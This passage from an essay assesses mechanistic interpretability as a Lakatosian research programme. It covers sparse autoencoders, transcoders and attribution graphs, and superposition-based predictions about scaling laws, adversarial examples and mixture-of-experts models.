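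This test was much harder than Conjecture's 2022 experiment, which had only twice as many features as dimensions. If we ignore its unknown constant, the compressed-sensing estimate from *Toy Models of Superposition* gives a limit of about 3,150 recoverable features in this setting, so the test was close to the limit of what is possible, but the TopK result shows that it could be done. The result was also a success for the TopK design that had nothing to do with shrinkage, and Korznikov and colleagues found it surprising.

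In a second version, some features were far more common than others, as they probably are in language. The TopK autoencoder recovered 43% of the directions, while the other three, including the Matryoshka design, recovered only 7–9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variation. Almost all the features they recovered were the most frequent ones.

### Tests against simpler methods

If a dictionary contains the features a model uses, it should help people to detect or change what the model is doing. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary linear probes detected harmful intent in users' requests better than probes built from latents did. The team then shifted its work away from autoencoders. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested conditions in which latents might have an advantage, such as scarce or mislabelled training examples. Autoencoders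 sometimes did better on individual datasets, but they gave no consistent advantage over standard methods.

*AxBench* (2025) tested steering, which means pushing a model towards a concept as it writes. The model received an everyday instruction, such as a request for a poem, while the experimenters tried to make it mention a concept such as baseball. A second language model gave 0, 1 or 2 points each for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. Sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines, and asking the model to include the concept worked best.

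Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that bad labels were partly to blame. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, and looked for latents that were active on posts with a particular tag. They kept the best matches and tuned the intervention strength separately for each. On some forums, the latents then performed nearly as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights, though prompting still performed better.

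This is a real improvement, but the comparison favours the autoencoders in two ways. Jørgensen and Hansen selected the best-fitting pairs of latent and label, and prompting also scored higher on these labels, perhaps because they were simpler. Their method also needs labelled data, which an autoencoder was supposed to make unnecessary. I find it more impressive that the scores hardly changed when they dropped the part of their selection that checked how each latent affects the model's output. Latents chosen only for the texts they respond to still had the effects that their labels suggested.

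The negative results contradict an auxiliary claim in the protective belt, that training for sparsity finds the most useful directions. They do not count against the linear representation hypothesis, because linear probes also use directions, and some of the methods that beat autoencoders at steering add a direction to the model's activations.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

A different kind of test is whether autoencoders score just as well on a network that has learned nothing. Thomas Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights and got quality scores similar to those for trained transformers. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped* attributes this result to the automated method of writing and scoring explanations. That is plausible, because latents for single tokens are easy to describe but reveal little about what a network has learned,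 and they were common in Bricken and colleagues' shuffled network. But researchers had used the same kind of score as evidence for autoencoders, so they cannot count it only when it is favourable.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the dictionary instead of the network. They compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted versions, mainly on Gemma 2 2B. In the first, the dictionary's directions stayed at their random starting values. In the second, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those values. In the third, the encoder's patterns stayed random, so chance determined which texts each latent responded to.

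They used four measures. The first was the share of variation explained. The second was how well a language model could predict, from a latent's description, which texts activate it. The third, a probing test, measured how well a single latent could detect a concept such as the language of a text, where guessing scores 0.50. The fourth, an editing test, measured whether swapping latents could make a model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.

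The version with partly free directions nearly matched the ordinary autoencoders. It scored 0.79 against their 0.85 on variation explained and 0.88 against 0.90 on descriptions, and at its best it edited facts slightly better. These are the most striking results in the paper, but that version is not very random, because its directions could still learn a good deal. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees, which is enough to give it a cosine of 0.6 with almost any target. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

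The versions with fully random parts are better controls, and their results are mixed. They explained only about 60% of the variation. With random directions, the editing score was 0.57–0.62, compared with 0.72–0.74 for the ordinary autoencoder, so training the directions clearly helps with editing. On the probing test, however, random directions scored 0.70, the same as trained ones. With over 70,000 latents to choose from, one is likely to track the concept by luck. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual tests are too easy, but they state that they are not rejecting autoencoders as such.

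This mostly affects the last of the four questions. A high score on descriptions or probing cannot confirm that a dictionary contains the network's features if a partly random dictionary scores about as well. This does not invalidate the tests of shrinkage, which measured something else.

### Are autoencoders for discovery?

In 2025, Kenny Peng and colleagues replied to the negative results by arguing that sparse autoencoders are good for discovering unknown concepts but poor for acting on known ones. Harmful intent is a known concept, and anyone who can collect labelled examples of it can train a probe to detect it, so it's not surprising that the probe does better than the autoencoder.

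In this reply, Peng and colleagues keep only one part of the original claim about autoencoders, that they are useful for discovery. In 2023 researchers also hoped that autoencoders would resolve superposition and find the features that a network itself uses. If they had, one or a few latents for harmful intent should have worked about as well as a probe. Peng and colleagues' position does not need this to be true. But they did not invent discovery as an excuse. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary by one of the people behind AxBench, says that free-form discovery without labels was always one of the main selling points.

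It can become a progressive change if it leads to a prediction that could fail. One candidate is that autoencoders will find more concepts that later checks confirm than other methods that need no labels, such as clustering or having a language model read the texts. A fair test would also count the cost. *Methodological disaster zone* estimates that the computation to train Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders, would cost $210,000–350,000. It also objects that nobody has shown that autoencoders reliably find a model's most general or most common concepts, so a researcher can infer very little from the absence of a latent.

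The results from 2026 bear on this prediction only indirectly, and they are not encouraging. In Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data, autoencoders missed the rare features, and an unknown concept is more likely to be rare than common. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* argues that good functional scores do not guarantee that the same latents will appear again. A defender can answer that it is acceptable for a tool that suggests ideas to be incomplete and unreliable, provided researchers check each suggestion independently. Jørgensen and Hansen's steering experiments are one way to do that. I think this answer is right, but it makes autoencoders an aid to finding hypotheses, a much smaller role than dividing a network into its real parts.

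In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso replies that people have given up too early. He admits that autoencoders did not help in his own research, but he expects better engineering to improve them, and suggests that an autoencoder could use earlier tokens when it chooses its latents. He also considers replacing the assumption that features are directions, which would change the claim about addition and scaling as well as the belt. *Methodological disaster zone*, which takes the opposing side, agrees that opinion changed too abruptly. It adds that the earlier enthusiasm was no better founded, since in August 2024 there was no record of successes to justify neglecting other methods. Lakatos would have allowed Garriga-Alonso to carry on, but would not have counted the expected improvements in the programme's favour until one of them worked.

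The table puts the four questions to each change.

| Failure | Change | Planned? | New prediction | Confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage | Gated, TopK and JumpReLU designs | Yes, sparsity already meant few active entries | Unbiased strengths, better directions | Yes, but only about autoencoders |
| Absorption | Matryoshka design | No, though it follows from the diagnosis | Less absorption, at some cost in accuracy | Yes, but this was the design's purpose |
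| Unexplained error | Error node | No | None (ad hoc in the first sense) | Nothing to confirm |
| Seed dependence | Retraining the network with its dictionary | Yes, close to an approach listed in 2022 | A unique description of each activation | Early support, for retrained networks only |
| Poor results on practical tasks | Restricting the claim to discovery | In part, as an original selling point | More confirmed discoveries than other label-free methods | Open |

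## Were transcoders and attribution graphs planned development or ad hoc repair?

A sparse autoencoder describes a network's activations at one place. It may show that a latent for Arabic script is active there, but not what activated the latent or what the latent affects. A second autoencoder one layer later does not settle this, because the neurons between the two are nonlinear. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, p + q − 1), where p and q are the strengths of two latents in the earlier layer. If p is 1 and q is 0, the neuron's activation is 0. If both are 1, its activation is 1, and removing either latent returns it to 0. The effect of p on the neuron depends on q, so no single number describes it. A real MLP layer has thousands of neurons.

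Researchers got around this by replacing the neurons with something easier to trace. The verdicts again come from applying Lakatos's criteria.

### What the plans said

The second claim of *Zoom In*, in 2020, was about the circuits that connect features. So for anyone who thought autoencoders had found better features, the obvious next task was to look for the circuits connecting them.

Part of the method dates from 2021. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who introduced the version of attribution graphs discussed here in *Circuit Tracing*, trace their treatment of attention to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). That paper separated explaining what a transformer does given where each token attends from explaining why it attends there. According to Ameisen and colleagues, it also discussed an extension to MLP layers that is essentially their own approach.

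By April 2024, Anthropic's main interpretability teams worked on dictionary learning, attention and circuits. An informal research update the company published that month refers to recent work that had already traced circuits between latents, and proposes a new way to train autoencoders. A feature both represents something about the input and affects the output. Ordinary training makes only the representation sparse, so the proposal added a penalty to make the effects on the output sparse too. In a brief trial on a one-layer transformer, the resulting latents seemed about as good as the usual ones. Researchers outside Anthropic were also planning in 2024 to use transcoders to find interactions between latents in successive layers.

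There is therefore strong evidence that the goal and the treatment of attention were planned, but weaker evidence that the particular tool was. In April 2024 Anthropic proposed a modified autoencoder, and a year later its researchers were using a different design. The change still wasn't ad hoc in the third sense, since a plan need not specify every detail.

### From transcoders to a replacement model

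A transcoder has the same two steps as a sparse autoencoder, but its target is different. If x is the vector that enters an MLP layer and y the vector that leaves it, then

z = ReLU(Ex + c) and y ≈ Dz + b.

The matrix E holds the patterns that the latents respond to, D holds the directions they write, and b and c are constants. Training rewards accurate predictions of y and penalises the total activation in z, whereas an autoencoder would be trained to reproduce x. Because a transcoder predicts the layer's output from its input, its latents can replace the layer's neurons. The output is then a sum of directions, and each direction excites a given latent in a later layer with a fixed strength.

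Barez and colleagues credit this method to Dunefsky and colleagues (2024), who also used it to draw graphs for single prompts. Ameisen and colleagues say their own graphs follow essentially the same core logic. Their main change was to let latents span several layers, because a network often represents the same thing in consecutive layers, and separate transcoders learn a new latent for it in each one.

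Crosscoders, another design from 2024, deal with this repetition by reading the activations of many layers at once:

z = ReLU(E₁h₁ + E₂h₂ + … + E_Lh_L + c).

Each layer then has its own decoder, which rebuilds that layer's activations from the shared list z, so one latent can represent something that persists through the network. This version has a drawback for tracing causes, because a latent that reads from the last layer cannot cause what happens in the first.

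A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) avoids the problem. Each of its latents reads from one layer only, but can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The predicted output of layer 3, for example, is

y₃ ≈ D₁₃z₁ + D₂₃z₂ + D₃₃z₃,

where D₁₃ holds the directions that latents in layer 1 write to layer 3. On a prompt that asked for the country that goes with Copenhagen, separate transcoders produced a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. The CLT collapsed them into latents in the first layer. This makes graphs shorter, but it needs many more decoders. For the 17 MLP layers of the research model that Ameisen and colleagues studied, a CLT has 17 × 18 / 2 = 153 of them, compared with 17 for separate transcoders. They estimate that training one with 5 million latents for the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a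 high-end AI chip.

Replacing all the MLP layers with the CLT gives a "replacement model", which keeps the original's attention layers. Its small errors build up from layer to layer, so a local version for each prompt uses the attention patterns from the original model's run and adds a correction wherever the CLT's prediction was off. These changes guarantee that the local version matches the original exactly on that prompt.

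### How to read an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows the local version at work. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active latents, the corrections (error nodes) and the candidate outputs. The lines between them, called edges, follow a simple rule:

edge = activation of the source × weight from source to target.

The weight depends on what the source writes and what the target reads. Suppose a latent for Michael Jordan writes the direction (0.6, 0.8), and a latent for basketball reads with the pattern (0.5, 0.25). The weight between them is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.5. Adding a second source, a latent for sport in general, gives the example three nodes.

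| Source | Activation | Weight to "basketball" | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Michael Jordan" | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "sport" | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

The basketball latent receives 2.0 + 1.2 = 3.2. If its threshold is 1.5, it is active with strength 3.2, and the Jordan latent contributes about 63% of that. The graph also yields the prediction that removing the Jordan latent would deactivate the basketball latent, because its input would drop to 1.2, which is below the threshold.

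When the latents belong to different tokens, an attention head carries information between them, and the weight includes how strongly the later token attends to the earlier one. Ameisen and colleagues hold these attention patterns fixed, along with the normalisation factors that rescale the network's activations. Otherwise, the weights would depend on the activations, and the edges would no longer add up to the target's input.

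Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. The researchers therefore remove the nodes that contribute least to the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20%.

### How far do the graphs match the network?

The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. This figure is for the largest CLT, which had 10 million latents, on a small 18-layer research model. To exclude easy cases, Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts on which the original was right with less than 80% confidence, so the rate for ordinary text is probably higher. But Barez and colleagues point out that the test used short texts similar to the CLT's training data, and that nobody has adequately tested such models on unfamiliar inputs.

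A graph can also be accurate without being informative. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the research, reports that only about 25% of prompts yielded satisfying insight. Ameisen and colleagues say they concentrated on cases where attention was not the crux. Their published examples therefore show what the method can find but are a poor guide to how often it succeeds.

The stronger evidence comes from interventions on the original model. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The graph contained one path that estimated the size of the sum and another that computed its last digit from latents for numbers ending in 6 and in 9. When the researchers suppressed the latents for the final 6, the last-digit path weakened, the size estimate hardly changed, and the model output 98 instead of 95 with high confidence. That looks like the right tens digit combined with the last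 digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the latents for the final 9 produced 91, however, not the 92 that the same reasoning predicts from 6 + 6. The researchers warn against reading much into such numbers.

They also compared pairs of latents more systematically, checking the influence that the graph attributed to the earlier latent against the effect on the later one of removing the earlier one. The rank correlation was 0.72. Transcoders, like autoencoders, are trained without interventions, so these results count as novel, as does the evidence that the model plans its rhymes in advance.

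The case studies are less demanding tests than they could be. The researchers usually changed several latents at once, checked mainly whether the effects went in the expected direction, and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Choosing the layers this way weakens the test because it uses the outcome to set up the experiment. They also kept attention fixed during the interventions, so these experiments could not have exposed errors caused by fixing it.

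The move to attribution graphs does better on the four questions than most of the later changes to autoencoders. It was a response to a known gap, and documents from 2020 and 2021 state the goal. The graphs also predict the results of particular interventions, and researchers have confirmed many of these predictions at least roughly. The predictions are about language models, not just about the tool. But the graphs depend on three devices that look more like repairs.

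### Anomalies in quarantine

Lakatos thought it can be rational to put an inconsistency into "some temporary, ad hoc quarantine" and carry on with the positive heuristic, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He was thinking of Niels Bohr's atom, in which electrons circled the nucleus without losing energy, although under the electromagnetic theory of the time they had to radiate it away. Bohr carried on and explained the spectrum of hydrogen. But Lakatos also held that a science that aims at truth must aim at consistency, so a quarantine is acceptable only if it is temporary.

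Error nodes are the clearest case. If the original network's activations would have given the basketball latent an input of 4.0 instead of 3.2, an error node supplies the missing 0.8. The node has no incoming edges, so the graph cannot show where the 0.8 came from, and nobody knows what it represents. Marks and colleagues had used similar nodes in circuits built from autoencoder latents. Anthropic's April 2024 update described their work and warned that the same procedure would produce a sparse circuit even if the dictionary contained no latents, because the circuit could be made up entirely of error nodes. So the company's researchers knew about this weakness about a year before they published graphs that relied on error nodes.

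The harm error nodes do depends on how much of the influence passes through them. Using a cross-layer transcoder on one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt's tokens, and the rest began in error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, they could trace only 37%. The cross-layer design therefore reduced the anomaly as well as recording it. But on a scrambled request for password-stealing software, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the graph could not show why the model refused.

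Holding attention patterns fixed hides more of the model's computation. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", language models tend to continue with "Sally". In 2021, researchers worked out how small attention-only models do this. One attention head passes information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Sally" also carries information about "Aunt". An induction head at the second "Aunt" can then attend to that position and copy "Sally". The attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku leaves out these steps and only contains edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally". Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that one might call this "a kind of regression".

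That is a serious admission by Lakatos's standards, because a new theory is supposed to keep the successes of the one it replaces. A defender can reply that nobody has given up the 2021 explanation, so the programme as a whole has lost nothing. I think that is right, but it means attribution graphs supplement the older methods and cannot yet replace them.

Holding attention fixed was also part of the plan. The 2021 paper did this as the first of two steps and described how to take the second, much as Newton began with a fixed sun although he knew the sun had to move. The second step is laborious because how strongly one token attends to another depends on pairs of latents, one at each token. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 235 active latents per token on average, so a single attention head could involve up to about 55,000 pairs (235²) for every two tokens.

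The third device is grouping latents by hand. Researchers looked for a latent that makes the model write "during" by testing twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with that word. No latent was active on all twelve. Larger dictionaries made the latents even more specific, as expected from splitting. The researchers therefore combined latents that play similar roles on a given prompt into "supernodes", a workaround they call ad hoc.

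Grouping latents into supernodes seems to me the most doubtful of the three, because the choice of groups depends on what the researchers want to show. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic methods, but found none that produced all the groupings they needed to illustrate their claims. If they group latents partly by their connections, a tidy diagram of those connections is no evidence that the groups are real. But a supernode still implies that its members will act together when suppressed, which an experiment can refute.

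### Has the quarantine ended?

Attention has seen the most progress. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kamath and colleagues, among others, for the view that induction heads take part in wider circuits of interacting latents. They also describe 2026 work in which Draye and colleagues fine-tuned a language model so that each attention head attends to only a few tokens. Performance stayed close to the original model's, and the graphs needed fewer intermediate components to connect one latent with another. The simpler explanation then applies to the altered network, as it does when a network is retrained together with its dictionary. Barez and colleagues still list whether CLTs can be extended to attention patterns as an open question.

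Other groups have also taken up the method. Two Anthropic Fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, wrote an open library for finding circuits, and Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring latents, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind. Outsiders can now check a published graph more easily, but the error nodes remain. The PyPI description of the library, *circuit-tracer*, still lists them among the sources whose effects it computes. Applications remain few. Barez and colleagues cite one study of how models judge which of two numbers is greater and another of multilingual representations, and suspect that the cost and difficulty of training CLTs have discouraged others.

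Ameisen and colleagues hoped that dictionaries with several levels of generality, such as the Matryoshka design, would make it unnecessary to group features into supernodes by hand. This is a definite proposal but not yet a result. The quarantine has loosened for attention, and for errors to the extent that CLTs leave less unexplained. Prout's followers waited most of a century for an explanation of chlorine's atomic weight, so it is too early to call the quarantine permanent.

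### The right output by the wrong mechanism

A CLT may also predict a layer's output perfectly without working as the layer does. For example, a network might answer "Denmark" whenever a text mentions Copenhagen. If every training text that mentions Copenhagen also mentions the Danish crown, a CLT that responds to the crown would make no mistakes on those texts. The difference would appear only if somebody gave it a text that mentions Copenhagen but not the crown, or intervened on one of the two.

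Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness for matching the original network's steps as well as its result. They found a possible failure in their own Copenhagen example. With separate transcoders, Copenhagen latents activate a Denmark latent, and the two kinds then reinforce each other from layer to layer. The CLT's shortcut hides this exchange. If the exchange also occurs in the original network, the CLT's shorter graph is easier to read because it leaves out part of the mechanism.

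To measure the problem, they made the same change to the activations in the local replacement model and in the original, and compared the effects on later layers. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The discrepancies grew with each further layer, especially in the size of the effects. Larger dictionaries, which reproduced the original's outputs more often, did slightly worse on the direction of the effects and clearly worse on their size. A better match in outputs can therefore accompany a worse match in mechanism, so the 50% figure is little evidence for or against faithfulness.

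The researchers reply that a CLT has less freedom than this might suggest, because it has to reproduce the output of every layer, not just the final answer, on a broad range of texts. They suspect that much of the error in size comes from holding the normalisation fixed, and propose training CLTs directly for faithfulness. They also recommend treating a graph as a source of hypotheses to test on the original model, which is a sensible way to use an imperfect instrument. Their response shows the negative heuristic at work, since their explanations concern the normalisation, the training and the design of the dictionary. They do not consider that the network may lack separable steps of the kind that a graph depicts. Their successful interventions give them some reason not to consider this, at least over short distances.

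### Interference weights

An attribution graph covers one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues say that the ultimate goal is a set of understandable units whose connections hold for every prompt, and that their graphs do not reach it. CLTs seem to offer a way to reach that goal, because weights between latents, such as the 0.5 between the Jordan and basketball latents, do not depend on the prompt as long as no attention head is involved. One could list all such weights and read the circuits from them.

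When the researchers did this for a latent that promotes the names of games, many of its strongest connections were to latents that had nothing to do with games. They call these interference weights. Millions of latents write to and read from the same residual stream, so nearly every pair has some weight between them, including pairs that are never active together, whose weights never affect what the network does. Superposition gives a reason to expect interference, since directions that are not quite at right angles overlap a little. Interference is therefore more an obstacle to using the theory than an anomaly for it.

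One remedy accounts for how often two latents are active together. The researchers multiply each weight by the source's average activation, using an average that counts texts more heavily when the target is strongly active on them. A weight of 0.9 from a latent that is never active with the target then scores 0, while a weight of 0.2 from a latent whose average is 3 scores 0.6. With this correction, many more of the game latent's top connections made sense. But some very small weights also got high scores, which suggests that the correction does more than remove interference. If the ranking depends mainly on which latents occur together, it may reflect the texts more than the network's wiring.

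The correction also fails for inhibition. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, latents for familiar names suppress latents that make the model say it cannot answer. If one latent reliably suppresses another, the two are hardly ever active together, so the connection scores close to zero even though it is strong. Ordinary attribution graphs also miss this kind of inhibition because they include only active latents. The researchers found the familiar-name circuit by comparing prompts about a known person, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, Michael Batkin.

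Their other remedy is to look only at latents that are active in a narrow domain. For sums of two numbers below 100, they could check each latent on all 10,000 possible prompts, and most of the connections made sense. For example, latents for particular pairs of final digits, such as 6 and 9, fed into latents for sums ending in 5. The researchers had at first mislabelled some of these latents because they relied on examples from ordinary text. They had, for instance, labelled the "6 and 9" latent as "sums ending in 5". Few other tasks let researchers check every possible input, so they expect labels to be less precise in less orderly domains, such as refusing a request, which involves many latents.

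## Which new facts has the programme predicted, and which were confirmed?

Lakatos gave credit mainly for predictions that expose a theory to failure. Clairaut made one when he used Newton's laws to deduce the date of Halley's comet's return before anyone could check it. If the comet had stayed away, Newtonians would have had to explain why. Galileo's discovery of four moons of Jupiter in January 1610 did not test a theory in this way. No theory had led him to expect the moons, and hardly any would have been damaged if Jupiter had turned out to have none.

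Most of the well-known results in mechanistic interpretability resemble Galileo's discoveries with the telescope, in that researchers observed them with new instruments rather than predicting them. The programme arguably deserves credit for these results too, because its instruments rely on its theory. Attribution graphs, for example, are built on the assumption that activations are sums of directions that influence one another. If this were badly wrong, interventions based on the graphs would rarely work. Biologists have also learned a great deal by looking through microscopes. Simon and colleagues see mechanistic interpretability as the biology of networks, and expect falsifiable, quantitative predictions to come from a separate "physics" of learning.

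This argument is limited because a discovery supports only the assumptions that researchers needed to make it. A result obtained without sparse autoencoders may support the wider programme, but it does not support sparse autoencoders. If a simpler tool gives the same result, the result supports only what the two tools have in common. The verdicts below are based on these criteria and Lakatos's.

### Does doubling a model's width halve its error?

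As language models grow, their average error in predicting text, or loss, falls along a regular curve called a scaling law. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) derive the shape of this curve from superposition.

Suppose that a network stores a very large number of features in m dimensions. When one feature is active, its interference with another adds a squared error equal to the square of the overlap between their directions. For directions chosen at random, the average squared overlap is 1/m. Careful arrangement cannot improve on this much, because with n directions of length 1 the largest squared overlap is always at least

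(n − m) / (m(n − 1)),

which is close to 1/m when n is much larger than m. Doubling the width should therefore halve the loss, almost regardless of how common the various features are.

Without superposition, the network would represent only the m most common features, and its loss would depend on how often the others occur. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss is proportional to 1/m^(α − 1). With α = 1.2, doubling the width would reduce the loss by only 13%. Liu and colleagues found that α is close to 1 for token frequencies in text, so without superposition, widening the network should reduce the loss very little.

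They first compared strong and weak superposition in a version of the 2022 toy model with 10,240 features, using a training setting that controls its strength. With strong superposition, the loss was roughly proportional to 1/m for three very different frequency distributions, while with weak superposition the curve depended on the distribution. They also found that very uneven frequencies make the loss fall faster than 1/m, which they can only partly explain.

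For real models, Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the matrix that turns the final activation vector into logits. In four families of open models, with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the squared overlaps were roughly proportional to 1/m. They then fitted the loss with

loss = C/m^a + constant,

where the constant covers errors that no increase in width would remove. The exponent a came out at 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for the Chinchilla models imply 0.88 ± 0.06.

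Researchers had known about scaling laws since 2020, so the fact was not new. It can still count as novel in Worrall's sense, because the predicted exponent of 1 follows from geometry and nobody adjusted it to fit the models. In this respect it resembles Einstein's 43 arcseconds, but the agreement is much less exact because both measured ranges lie below 1.

Liu and colleagues also have to assume that the part of the loss that depends on depth behaves like the part that depends on width, because wider models are usually deeper too. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) attributes the effect of depth to averaging across layers instead of superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) that the test covers only the final matrix. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a few thousand dimensions has to use overlapping directions in that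 matrix, so finding overlap there reveals little about the middle layers, where interpretability researchers mostly look for features.

Liu and colleagues also cite a rival theory that gives 1/m. If many parts of a network perform the same task with independent errors, averaging reduces the error in proportion to the number of parts. They reply that this applies mainly to networks with more parameters than necessary, which probably doesn't describe large language models.

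It is also unclear how far from 1 the exponent would have to be for the prediction to count as a failure. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) reports 1.30 ± 0.01 for a different toy model and presents this as close agreement. Doubling the width leaves 50% of the removable loss if the exponent is 1, 53% if it is 0.91, and 41% if it is 1.30. If 0.91 and 1.30 both count as confirmation, the prediction was less risky than it looks.

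### Why can tiny changes fool a network?

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. An altered photograph may look the same to people as the original. Researchers have known for more than a decade that such examples exist and that a change designed to fool one network often fools another.

Superposition could explain why small, deliberate changes to an input can fool a network. Suppose that a feature's direction overlaps by 0.2 with the directions of 100 other features. On an ordinary input, few of these are active and the network can suppress the interference. But an attacker can raise all 100 by 0.05 each. Each increase adds only 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 to the target feature, but together they add 1, enough to make the feature seem present when it is absent. If the directions were at right angles, the same change would add nothing to the target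 feature.

Elhage and colleagues found in 2022 that their toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples when superposition formed, and that vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to say how much of the vulnerability in real networks superposition caused, and acknowledged compelling theories that did not mention it. They published the suggested link three years before anyone tested it in detail.

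*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) extended the toy experiments. Gorton and Lewis trained networks to store 100 features in 20 dimensions and made the features rarer in steps, which increased superposition. Vulnerability to adversarial attacks also rose, apart from a dip when the features formed opposite pairs. When they trained the networks to resist these attacks, the number of features per dimension fell.

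They then tested ResNet18, an image classifier. Nobody can measure superposition in it directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders on its activations and used the reconstruction error as a substitute. Versions of the classifier that resisted attacks better had lower reconstruction errors at the same number of active latents. Attacked images also activated more latents. In the last stage of the network, the average number of active latents rose from 126 to 351 under a strong attack, but only to 128 under a weaker one.

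In a footnote, Gorton and Lewis argue that Popper would give their hypothesis credit "for predicting a surprising phenomenon", even if someone finds another explanation later. Lakatos would agree that the order of events matters. But Gorton and Lewis observed a lower reconstruction error, and activations might be easier to reconstruct for reasons unrelated to superposition. They say they could not think of any such reason, though Shi and colleagues still regard the possibility as untested.

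*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) also used sparse autoencoders but measured superposition differently, estimating the effective number of features from how evenly activation is spread over the latents. Training against attacks reduced this number when the task was hard for the network's size, but could increase it when the task was easy. If the measure is sound, this refutes the prediction that such training always reduces superposition. A defender can object that the measure depends on autoencoders, but the same objection applies to Gorton and Lewis's result for ResNet18.

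Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, avoided autoencoders in their main experiments. They studied classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output, so that they could read each class's direction from the weights. For a simple linear network, they proved that the most effective small change to an input is proportional to

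Eᵀ(w₂ − w₁),

where E is the matrix that maps the input into the narrow layer, and w₁ and w₂ are the directions of the correct class and the wrong one. Attacks found by a standard search method had a cosine similarity of 0.92–0.97 with this formula.

That agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because in any linear network, with or without superposition, the formula gives the direction in which the wrong class gains fastest on the correct one. Two other results are more informative. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the class directions were at right angles and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. Attacks also transferred more often between networks that arranged their directions more similarly. The transfer rate was 5% when training left the arrangement free and 98% when correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network.

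Stevinson and colleagues then tested image classifiers. An attack that turned a truck into a car also raised or lowered the scores for unrelated classes, such as horse and ship. The overlaps between class directions predicted the pattern of these side effects. For ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional layer is an extreme case, because it reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 89% to 59%.

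In the best-known rival explanation, published in 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that photographs contain patterns that people cannot see but that help to predict the label. Networks learn these patterns, and an attacker can alter them. This also explains why attacks transfer, since different networks learn the same patterns from the same data. The existence and transfer of adversarial examples therefore do not favour either theory. The dependence of vulnerability on how directions are arranged is better evidence for superposition, which implies that the same pattern can be safe in one arrangement and exploitable in another. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for this kind of vulnerability but not necessary.

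### A prediction about mixtures of experts

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues made a less famous but more clearly dated prediction that mixture-of-experts models would have less superposition than ordinary, dense models. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many small networks, called experts, and only a few of them run for each token.

Their reason was the amount of computation required. Suppose one neuron serves ten features, each active 1% of the time and rarely together, so that the neuron is active about 10% of the time. Ten separate neurons would each be active 1% of the time, which adds up to the same amount of activity. A dense model has to compute all ten neurons for every token, so sharing one neuron takes less computation. If a model computes only the active neurons, separate ones take no more computation and cause no interference.

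Two later results are consistent with the prediction. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found that toy models with experts consistently had cleaner neurons than dense ones, though without the sudden changes seen in dense toy models. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) tested language models by training classifiers to detect a concept from a few neurons. In the experts, a classifier using a single neuron often did nearly as well as one using a larger group, while single-neuron classifiers did much worse in dense models.

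Shi and colleagues nevertheless say they found no direct test of the prediction. Clean neurons are not the same as an absence of superposition, as the toy network for "bank" showed. Shi and colleagues also describe work by Kong and colleagues, who made neurons less polysemantic by splitting them into several more sparsely connected ones. Random splits worked nearly as well as chosen ones, so sparse wiring may produce cleaner neurons by itself. The prediction has passed its first tests, but nobody has yet compared the number of features per dimension in the two kinds of model.

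### What did researchers find by looking?

Induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, are the oldest of the major discoveries. For *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Catherine Olsson and colleagues followed a range of models through training. During a short period early on, induction heads formed and the models became much better at using earlier parts of a text to predict later ones (in-context learning).

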